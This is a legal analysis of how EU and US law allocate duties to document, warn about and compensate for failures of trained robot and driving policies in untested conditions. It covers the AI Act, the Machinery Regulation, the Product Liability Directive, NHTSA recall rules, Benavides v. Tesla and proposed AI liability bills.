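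The new provider takes over all the provider's duties, including responsibility for the instructions. In the first situation, the companies can allocate the duties differently by contract. The original provider is no longer responsible for that particular system under the Act, but it must help the new provider. Since the 2026 amendments, this help has expressly included technical documentation, access for testing, and information about "known limitations and failure modes". A company that withholds them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies.

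Under this duty, the original provider must inform a company that rebrands or changes its system, whereas Article 13 covers the organisations that use the system. But the duty has a large gap, because the original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. One sentence on a model card might be enough, so the developers who disclose least about their policies could avoid the duty with almost no effort. "Known" failure modes also exclude those that the developer never looked for.

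Article 25 separately requires providers of high-risk systems and their component suppliers to agree in writing on what information and technical access the supplier will give. Suppliers who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

### What deployers must do

Article 26 covers organisations that use high-risk systems. According to Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024), their main duties are to follow the instructions, monitor the system and, if a risk appears, inform the relevant parties and suspend use. The people who oversee the system must have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

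Deployers who control the input data must also ensure that it is "relevant and sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose, as Blue Note Logic's *Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* notes. For a robot, the input data is largely what its cameras record. A hospital that moves the lamps in its operating theatre changes that data, so this duty could require it to check whether the new light is within the range the provider tested. The hospital can check this only if the instructions state that range.

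Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on those workers in the workplace, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. This provision does not require employers to explain how the system might fail.

### What makers of general-purpose models must tell others

A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of tasks and can be built into many products. Since August 2025, makers of these models have had to give companies that build on them enough documentation to gain a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. Makers of models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply.

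Annex XII, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, sets out the minimum content. It includes the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system it suits, its acceptable uses, and how it interacts with outside hardware and software. It also covers the model's architecture, its input and output formats, and the type and origin of its training data. The annex does not list test results or the conditions in which the model fails. A maker could therefore supply every listed item without telling a robot company which camera angles the model can handle, although it would then have to argue that it had explained the model's limitations.

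Many robot policies may fall outside these duties. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggested treating a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A VLA model that outputs only motor commands does not meet this criterion, even if its developers built it from a language model that does. The criterion is only indicative, so a regulator could still decide that a policy with many skills is general-purpose.

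Open releases have further exemptions. A maker who publishes a general-purpose model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence does not have to supply the Annex XII documentation, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act also exempts free and open-source releases of complete AI systems, unless someone markets them as high-risk or they fall under the bans or the transparency rules for systems such as chatbots and image generators. Publishing weights for download is not enough to qualify. For example, a licence that forbids commercial use is not normally considered open-source.

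### Robots under the Machinery Regulation

The 2026 amendments moved machinery, which includes industrial robot arms, into the part of Annex I that already covered cars and aircraft. Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to products in that part, so Articles 13 and 24 to 26 will not directly bind the company that sells a high-risk arm or the dealer and warehouse that handle it.

In place of these articles, the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), by 2 August 2028. The new requirements must reflect Article 13 and the rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as relocated, not dropped, which is accurate for Article 13. However, Articles 24, 25 and 26 are not among the rules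 that the new requirements must reflect. The Machinery Regulation has its own duties for dealers and modifiers, but the Commission does not have to copy the rule that a developer must disclose known failure modes to the company that takes over its system.

Many arms will not be high-risk. The packing policy may well be a safety component, because the amended Act includes any system whose malfunction would endanger health and safety, and a badly controlled arm can hit someone. But the arm is high-risk only if machinery law also requires third-party assessment. The relevant category in the Machinery Regulation is machinery in which "self-evolving" machine learning performs a safety function. The arm may be in this category if a learned detector stops it when a person approaches, but probably is not if an ordinary laser scanner does so and the learned policy only packs boxes. A wireless connection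 makes no difference, because the amended Act does not count third-party assessments that concern only risks such as radio interference.

The word "self-evolving" clearly describes a robot that continues to learn in the warehouse. It is less clear whether the word covers a neural network whose weights never change after sale, since the network's behaviour came from training but no longer evolves.

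Every machine, high-risk or not, must meet the regulation's general safety requirements from 20 January 2027. Until then, an older directive with similar principles applies. The manufacturer must eliminate hazards through design where possible, guard against those that remain, and only then warn users about any risks that are left. The instructions must describe these remaining risks and warn against misuse that experience has shown to be likely.

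For robots with self-evolving behaviour, the manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards that are foreseeable at the time of sale and arise from the robot's intended evolution. The control system must not let the robot act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the robot at all times. These limits are valuable because they apply however unusual the input is. For example, a force limit protects a worker whether or not the system detects that the lighting has changed.

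### Liability for defective software

The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) sets out who must compensate people after an accident, whereas the machinery rules and the AI Act cover what companies must do beforehand. The directive replaces one from 1985 and covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

The directive expressly treats software as a product, whether it runs in a machine or in the cloud. The developer of an AI system is its manufacturer. An injured person must generally prove that the product was defective, that harm occurred, and that the defect caused it, but need not prove that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers injury to people and damage to private property, but not damage to property used only for professional purposes. If the arm drops a crate on a worker's foot, the worker can claim for the injury,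 but the warehouse has to rely on its contract or other law for the broken goods.

A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, several of which are especially relevant to trained policies:

- the instructions and other information supplied with the product
- reasonably foreseeable use
- the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale
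- safety requirements, and any recall
- for a product meant to prevent harm, whether it failed to do so

The last point could matter for a detector sold as a safety device, which can be defective because it missed the danger it was meant to detect, even if it rarely raises a false alarm.

Warnings can help a manufacturer by affecting the safety that users may expect, but according to the directive's preamble, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and listing many possible side effects does not remove liability. The warning "Not tested with items over 1 kg" would help the manufacturer if a trained integrator ignored it. It would help less if the arm looked able to lift 5 kg, workers predictably gave it heavier items, and a cheap weight sensor could have prevented this.

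The preamble also makes a manufacturer responsible for a product it designed with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour. A company whose robot arm learns from each day's work therefore can't defend itself merely by pointing out that the arm learned the dangerous behaviour in the warehouse.

Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could often escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. The new directive removes this defence when the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update that is still within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer that can supply updates has that control. If it learns in May that low sunlight makes its robot arms drop things, could send a correction in June and does nothing, it could be liable for an injury in September even if the arm met every safety expectation on the day of sale.

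A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it also counts as a manufacturer. It can avoid liability by proving that the defect concerns a part the modification did not affect. This could be hard to prove for a neural network, because retraining on new items can change how the policy handles old ones.

An EU distributor can usually be held liable only if the injured person cannot identify a responsible company in the EU, asks the distributor to name one or to name its own supplier, and gets no answer within a month. A distributor that keeps its invoices can normally avoid liability because it can name its supplier.

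The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Uploading such software to an open repository does not in itself count as supplying it commercially. A company that later builds the software into a product and sells that product is liable for the software's defects. It is unclear whether the exemption covers a business that gives away a robot policy but sells the computers that run it.

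Injured people also gain better access to evidence. Once a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include test results and records of earlier failures. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, so leaving out a required warning can weaken the manufacturer's defence. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption.

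Each member state has to put the directive into its own law. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025, a year before the deadline. A directive does not normally create duties between private parties by itself, so an injured worker in a country that misses the deadline would have to rely on the older national law. Courts must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can. A company that sells arms in several countries therefore has to check the law in each one.

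### US rules on vehicle defects and owner notices

In US vehicle law, Part 573 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires a manufacturer to report a safety defect to NHTSA within five working days of determining that it exists. The report must identify the vehicles, estimate the share that have the defect, describe the defect and its risk, list the events that led to the determination, and state the planned remedy. Waymo filed these reports for its recalls.

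Part 577 covers the notice to owners, which the manufacturer must normally send within 60 days of reporting the defect. If no remedy is ready, it sends an interim notice first and another one later. The notice must explain the following in plain terms:

- what may go wrong
- the operating conditions that may cause it
- any warning sign that may come first
- what the owner can do to reduce the risk before the repair

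For a driving policy that fails in low sun, these items would describe the dangerous condition well. Owners of a recalled car may thus receive more specific information about that condition than users of most robot policies receive about any dangerous condition. A dealer must also repair a new car under recall before delivering it to a buyer. This rule is stricter and simpler than the EU rule, which requires dealers to act on what they know.

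These rules are weak in their timing, because neither part requires a manufacturer to describe its training data or list the weather conditions it has not tested before it has found a defect. The five days begin when the manufacturer decides, or should in good faith have decided, that a defect exists. That decision can be difficult with a learned policy, because a single crash in fog may result from a defect, a driver's mistake or a situation that no car could have handled.

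### One robot arm and its supply chain

Suppose a Dutch company downloads an open-weight policy that an American university laboratory released under an open-source licence. The company retrains the policy with 4,000 demonstrations, installs it in a robot arm, and sells the arm under its own name through a German dealer in March 2027. The arm has an ordinary laser scanner for safety, so the learned policy performs no safety function. In the table, we assume that Germany's new liability law is in force.

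| Party | Must document | Must warn | Must correct or recall | Liability for an injured worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Probably nothing | No specific duty | No | Probably none under the directive |
| Dutch company | Risk assessment, technical file, declaration of conformity, instructions | Remaining risks and likely misuse; later dangers | Yes | Yes, as manufacturer |
| German dealer | Checks the marking, declaration and instructions | Tells the manufacturer and authorities about a risk | Stops sales and makes sure someone corrects or recalls the arm | Only if it can't identify a responsible company or its supplier |
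| Warehouse | Assesses risks to its workers | Instructs and trains workers | Stops using an unsafe arm | Depends on national workplace law |

Nearly all the legal duties fall on the Dutch company, although the laboratory knows most about the original training. The company can test the finished arm, but it can't easily find out which lighting or camera positions were rare in the laboratory's data, and the law gives it no clear right to that information. It could pay the laboratory for the information under a contract or choose a better-documented policy. The website that hosted the weights probably has no legal duty as long as it does not market the policy as its own product.

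Small changes to the example move the duties:

- If the dealer sells the arm under its own brand, it becomes a manufacturer under both the Machinery Regulation and the liability directive.
- If the Dutch company were in Japan, the firm that brought the arm into the EU would be an importer, with more to check than a dealer and with liability for injuries.
- If the warehouse retrains the policy to lift glass, it may become responsible as a modifier under machinery law, but only if the change is substantial in the legal sense. Whether it also becomes a manufacturer under the liability directive is less certain if it never passes the arm on to anyone else.
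- If a learned detector replaces the laser scanner, third-party assessment may become compulsory, and from August 2028 the manufacturer would also have to meet the new AI requirements.

If the same company put the policy in a surgical robot and sold the robot after August 2028, the AI Act would apply directly and the company would be the provider. The laboratory would still have no duty to disclose failure modes if its release had clearly excluded high-risk uses, or if the Act's open-source exemption applied.

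### Conditions that nobody tested

All the EU rules depend on what is "foreseeable", and none explains how this applies to a condition that nobody tested. The Dutch company can easily foresee that a warehouse will have sunlight and glossy cartons, but without a test it can't know how much the two together might cut the success rate.

Article 13 refers to "known and foreseeable" circumstances that may affect accuracy, but to "known or foreseeable" circumstances that may lead to harm. Taken literally, this would let a provider leave out an untested effect on accuracy that was foreseeable but not known, yet require it to mention the same condition if it might injure someone. The difference may be careless drafting, and a court could ignore it. For a robot that handles heavy or sharp objects, the stricter "or" wording will often apply anyway, because a loss of accuracy can cause an injury.

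A workable standard is to judge foreseeability by what a competent provider would know. Published experiments have repeatedly shown that moved cameras and unusual starting poses can ruin a policy's performance, so a provider could hardly call these effects unforeseeable just because it had not tested its own arm. A broader reading would require warnings about every condition that might plausibly cause trouble, which fits poorly with the demand that instructions be concise as well as complete. A narrower one, covering only effects that the provider itself has reason to expect, would reward providers that test little.

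The liability directive's defence for undiscoverable defects depends on the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge, not on what the manufacturer knew. Member states may restrict or exclude this defence. A manufacturer could not use it for a defect that a day of tests with a moved camera would have revealed. Its case would be stronger if the defect appeared only under a rare combination of five changes, since nobody can test every combination. The injured worker could reply that the exact combination is irrelevant, because researchers already know that policies can act confidently in unfamiliar states and because a safe arm should limit the harm when that happens.

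A supplier can reduce this uncertainty by listing the conditions it tested and adding physical limits that work even when an unfamiliar condition goes unrecognised. For example, if sunlight and glossy cartons together make the policy swing the arm towards a walkway, a fence can protect the worker even though nobody foresaw that combination.

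## Court cases and the dispute over who should bear the duty to warn

No general US statute lists what a supplier must tell the users of a trained policy. Disputes about missing warnings fall mostly under state product liability law, which judges have developed case by case and apply after an injury. No US court appears to have decided whether a supplier should have warned that its policy might fail in conditions missing from its training data. The closest case concerns a fatal Tesla crash in Florida. A jury decided it in August 2025, and Tesla has appealed.

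### What an injured person has to prove

A failure-to-warn claim concerns a risk that the supplier knew about or should have known about. Sharkey (2024) explains in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that most US courts now ask whether the supplier's warnings were reasonable. Failing to test a product is a poor defence, because courts can also require manufacturers to test adequately. But suppliers need not warn of dangers that are obvious or already known to the user.

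The warning must also be adequate. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), which sent most of the Tesla case to trial, sets out Florida's rules. A warning must make the possible harm apparent, and courts consider how likely it is to reach the people who will use the product. "Do not load items over 1 kg" is therefore only an instruction, because it doesn't tell users that heavier items can fly out of the gripper and cause serious injury.

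The injured person must then show that the inadequate warning caused the injury. In Florida, a user who never read the existing warning usually loses, since better wording would not have prevented the injury. Bystanders can sue too, but their claims may depend on whether the user read the warning. In one Florida case, a woman sued a paint manufacturer for failing to warn the painters at her workplace about fumes, and the court rejected her claim because the painters had not read the label. A worker beside a robot arm could lose for the same reason if the manager never read the manual.

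The duty to warn can continue after sale. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US law, supports a later warning if the supplier knows or should know of a substantial risk, the supplier can identify the people at risk, those people probably don't know of the danger and could act on a warning, and the risk justifies the burden of giving one. A company with a list of its customers can meet these conditions more easily than a laboratory whose weights anyone can download anonymously.

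A supplier may also have a defence if the user is sophisticated enough that they should already have known of the danger. An integrator who trains policies for a living should know that moving a camera can ruin performance, but could not know from expertise alone that a particular laboratory recorded all its demonstrations under ceiling lights.

The other defence is that an intermediary should have passed the warning on. Drug manufacturers can generally warn the doctor instead of each patient. A developer could similarly argue that it warned the integrator, who should have warned the warehouse. This defence works only if the developer gave the integrator the necessary information, just as a doctor can't warn patients about a side effect that the manufacturer never disclosed.

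### Failures that a supplier expects but cannot name

A supplier may know that its policy will fail somewhere without knowing where or why. If it has sold robot arms to 500 sites, and experience suggests that one site in 20 has some condition that makes the policy dangerous, it can expect about 25 dangerous sites. A drug manufacturer also can't tell which patients will suffer a side effect, but it can name the side effect on the label.

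A supplier's warning that the arm "may behave unpredictably in unfamiliar conditions" would be true, but it wouldn't tell the manager what to change. If courts accepted it as adequate, any supplier could print it and save the cost of testing. But no supplier could comply with a requirement to name every dangerous condition.

Causation is also hard to prove. Someone hurt in low sunlight could plausibly argue that a specific warning would have led the manager to hang a blind, since the manager can see the sunlight. The argument is weaker for a slight change in camera angle, which nobody at the site would have noticed even with a warning.

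A supplier could instead tell users how to test the arm at their own site. For example, it could require 60 attempts in the morning and 60 in the late afternoon, with nobody within reach of the arm, before work begins. If the arm makes no dangerous movement in 60 attempts, the true rate of such movements under those conditions is probably below 5%. This testing can reveal problems the supplier didn't foresee, such as failures caused by sunlight, but a test in June can still miss failures caused by the lower sun in October.

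### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation system. Autopilot's limit on such roads was 45 miles per hour, but McGee overrode it by pressing the accelerator, which took the car to 62. Then he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was seriously injured.

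The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Chevrolet, but it did not brake or sound an alert for them. Autopilot shut down with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before the crash. The car was then about 46 metres away, and even with immediate hard braking it would have needed about 48 metres to stop. McGee admitted that he could have seen the junction clearly from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds before reaching it, if he had been watching the road.

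The victims' side argued that the design had two main defects. The first was that the software let drivers use automated steering on county roads, although Tesla's manual restricted it to highways and limited-access roads. By 2019 General Motors already confined its Super Cruise system to suitable roads, and federal accident investigators had recommended that Tesla and other carmakers set such limits. The second alleged defect was that Tesla did too little to keep drivers attentive. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that McGee's inattention had disabled Autopilot 23 times in three months, and that each time he could restore it by shifting into park and back into drive.

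On the warnings, Tesla argued that everyone knows that driving without looking is dangerous. Judge Beth Bloom saw the relevant danger as relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and found that a jury could consider that danger less obvious. The name "Autopilot" and Tesla's public claims suggested that the system was more capable than it was. McGee, the driver, accepted that he was responsible for the car, but he had thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes.

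Messages on the car's screen told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. Bloom treated these as instructions rather than warnings because they did not mention injury or death. The manual did so repeatedly, and its wording appeared clear to her, but McGee had never read it. Ordinarily, that failure to read the manual would have defeated a claim based on it. But an expert testified that the electronic manual was hard to access on the car's touchscreen, so a jury could decide whether Tesla was to blame for McGee not reading the warnings.

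This reasoning could matter for robot policies whose most useful warnings are in a separate FAQ or a discussion thread. A developer who puts a clear warning where few users will find it may not have warned them adequately.

Bloom dismissed two other claims. The victims could not sue over misleading statements they had not relied on themselves. They also could not claim a manufacturing defect, since nothing indicated that McGee's car differed from Tesla's intended design. They had suggested that mistakes in AI software might count as manufacturing defects, but she refused to make an exception for new technology. If other courts agree, claims about a policy that fails the same way on every robot will usually concern its design or warnings.

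### The verdict and the appeal

The jury found the driver, McGee, 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports that Tesla had to pay more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had earlier refused to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025). Unlike most people killed or hurt in Autopilot crashes, the victims were bystanders. In most states, a driver found 67% responsible would have collected nothing.

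Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal (2026)). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending. Electrek reports that Florida's attorney general has also given the appeals court arguments that overlap with those behind a failed state bill to limit the liability of driver-assistance manufacturers.

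In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups argue against the verdict on the grounds that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented this crash and that Florida law does not require features that were not yet customary. They add that automatic braking for objects outside the lane might have caused cars to brake for no reason. Their main objection is that the verdict would discourage companies from adding features that save lives, because Tesla would have faced less risk of liability if it had left Autopilot out. They also warn that longer lists of obvious dangers lead people to ignore warnings.

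Experiments on complacency suggest that automation can make people watch less closely, so a car with Autopilot may need safeguards that an ordinary car doesn't. The objection about incentives is serious, but it assumes Autopilot left the original danger unchanged. The risk of needless braking is a strong objection to the braking claim, but a weaker one to restricting Autopilot to certain roads, as General Motors had already done with its own system.

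Benavides is relevant to distribution shift because Tesla let drivers use Autopilot outside the operating domain described in its own manual. But nothing in the order shows that Tesla's training data lacked county roads, and the car recognised the main hazards. Software can also easily check the road type on a map. The case is therefore a better guide to limits that a supplier has stated and could enforce than to conditions that nobody has tested.

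### Marketing and chatbot cases

California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses car manufacturers and dealers, accused Tesla in 2022 of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". In December 2025 the department adopted an administrative judge's finding against Tesla but gave the company time to change its marketing before any suspension of sales. Claims Journal reported that Tesla avoided the suspension in February 2026. The dispute concerned advertising, and the department did not have to show that a policy had failed in unfamiliar conditions. The case is still relevant to the duty to warn because a misleading name can undo the effect of an accurate warning.

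Buyers have brought separate class actions over Tesla's self-driving claims. In one, which is also about what Tesla promised, the company argues that there is no proof that all the buyers saw the disputed statement on its website, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*.

In Garcia v. Character Technologies, Megan Garcia sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son, who had used the app heavily, died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed, including failure to warn. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided what warning the company owed.

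The Garcia case shows that a court may apply product liability law to AI software, but the complaint was about dangers to children in ordinary use of the app, not distribution shift. Five weeks after the ruling, Judge Bloom cited it in the Tesla case for the familiar rule that a person who already knows a risk can't blame a missing warning. So far, these judges have mostly fitted AI into existing law.

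### One injury, several possible defendants

In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a packing policy under ceiling lights and publishes the weights on a hosting site. An integrator retrains the policy and sells it in a robot arm to an American warehouse. When low sunlight falls on the bin, the arm swings a crate into a visiting delivery driver, whose losses are $1 million. Nobody had tested the policy in sunlight, and none of the documents mention lighting.

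Those who would hold the developer responsible argue that only the developer knows how it trained the policy. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, says that developers of the most capable models have "functionally exclusive access" to training data, test results and other essential information. In the example, only the developer in the chain could have written "All demonstrations recorded under ceiling lights" with confidence, and it could have done so without running any extra tests.

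To support holding developers responsible, Sharkey cites Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries, a US Supreme Court case about turbines. The Court held that the turbine manufacturer could have a duty to warn even though other companies had added the parts containing asbestos. Sharkey compares the developer of an AI model to the turbine manufacturer. The comparison is less clear for a robot arm, where the integrator made the whole product and the policy is a part. The Court reasoned that the maker of the whole product is often better placed than a parts maker to warn about the combination, which could favour making the integrator give the warning. The case also arose under maritime law, so state courts don't have to follow it.

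The argument for placing the duty on the deployer is that only the deployer knows the conditions of use. Tesla argued similarly in Benavides that the driver of a partially automated car decides when using the system is appropriate. The warehouse manager in the example sees the sunlight every afternoon and could cheaply hang a blind, but has no reason to unless they know that the light matters. A duty on the deployer would therefore work poorly for hazards that depend on the training data, though it would work well for those that anyone can recognise.

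Placing the whole duty to warn on the deployer would also change what an injured person can recover. If the crate had hit a warehouse employee, workers' compensation would normally replace a lawsuit against the deployer as employer. Workers' compensation doesn't require proof of fault, but it usually pays less than a court would award. The employee would then have no full claim against anyone.

Defenders of open release argue that hosting sites and publishers of open weights should not bear the duty to warn, because neither can trace the people who download a model or control what they do with it. Critics of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, made a similar point about control. In the example, the hosting site doesn't know about the lighting and may have no way to contact the integrator.

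The difficulty of tracing users is a good reason not to require individual notices after release, but a weaker reason to excuse a publisher for giving no warning at release. The publisher knows how it trained the policy even if it doesn't know who will download it, so it could have mentioned the ceiling lights. The hosting site could require uploaders to list untested conditions and could display reports of later failures on the model's page. None of this requires tracing anyone, though a small volunteer project would find even these duties harder to meet than a company would.

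### Sharing the duty

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill of July 2026 for US state legislatures, spreads liability along the whole supply chain. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, focuses on developers and deployers. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new Congress begins in January 2027.

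| Party | AI LEAD Act | Model bill |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Liable for unreasonable design or inadequate warnings | Liable as manufacturer, even after routine retraining by others |
| Hosting site | No separate role | Liable as a distributor if it operates in the course of business |
| Integrator | Liable if it substantially modifies the system | Liable as a deployer |
| Warehouse | Liable mainly if it modifies or intentionally misuses the system | Liable as a deployer |

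Under the model bill, a party is liable only if its conduct was a proximate cause of the harm, meaning a cause close enough to count legally. A model can be defective if anyone in the chain knew or should have known of a risk and failed to adequately warn those further along. Courts must also consider whether the developer documented the model's limits and "intended operational envelope", which is similar to an operating domain. Developers can't use the model's unexpected behavior as a defense. They must keep test results and other safety records for at least six years, and a court may hold missing records against them, so a developer would gain less by avoiding tests in sunlight.

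The bill makes the parties jointly and severally liable, so the injured person can collect the whole sum from any of them. Suppose a jury awards the driver $1 million and assigns 50% of the fault to the integrator, 25% to the developer, 20% to the warehouse and 5% to the hosting site. Suppose also that the integrator is bankrupt. If each party owes only its own share, as Tesla did for compensation in Benavides, the driver recovers $500,000. Under the bill, the driver could recover the full $1 million, possibly all from the hosting site. The site could then seek contributions from the developer and the warehouse.

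This protects the driver well, but it could lead hosting sites to remove policies from small developers whose share they might have to pay. It isn't certain that a site would have to pay a developer's share, because the bill makes each party liable only "to the extent" that it was a proximate cause, and a court might read that phrase as limiting each party to its own share. The bill also defines deployers to include anyone who makes a model available to others, and a distributor can't be a deployer, so under a literal reading the hosting site may be a deployer rather than a distributor. That would make little difference to its liability, since the bill treats both roles alike.

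The bill may not cover the example. It applies to models that can perform tasks in at least two areas of human thought, such as language and planning, and that could cause serious harm without human control. It excludes a model designed and deployed only for one well-defined task in a constrained setting, such as a policy trained purely to pack boxes. A general VLA model that the integrator retrained for packing might still qualify, because its developer designed it for more than one task. Two arms that cause the same injury in the same sunlight could therefore fall under different rules.

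The AI LEAD Act defines AI systems broadly enough to cover either arm. The driver would still have to show that the risk from sunlight was foreseeable and that a reasonable warning would have reduced it. The integrator might be liable because it retrained the policy, but the parties could dispute whether the retraining was a substantial modification. The warehouse would probably not be liable under the bill if it used the arm as instructed.

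### When a warning is not enough

If the developer had written "Not tested in sunlight", the integrator had passed this warning on, and the manager had forgotten it by October, the driver could still argue that the arm should have stopped by itself. The Restatement favours a safer design over a warning when the design is reasonable and the warning would leave a significant risk. Under the model bill, it also matters whether people could realistically have stopped the system in time, so a stop button that nobody can reach would count for little.

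The defendants would reply that a detector is not automatically a reasonable design, because existing ones such as FIPER often raise false alarms. Under Florida's risk-utility test, the driver would have to show that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the foreseeable risk. A general OOD detector might not qualify if it kept stopping the arm and still missed the dangerous movement. A simple sensor that pauses the arm when light levels are outside the tested range would be easier to defend in court, because engineers can measure its errors in advance and it doesn't need to detect every unfamiliar state.
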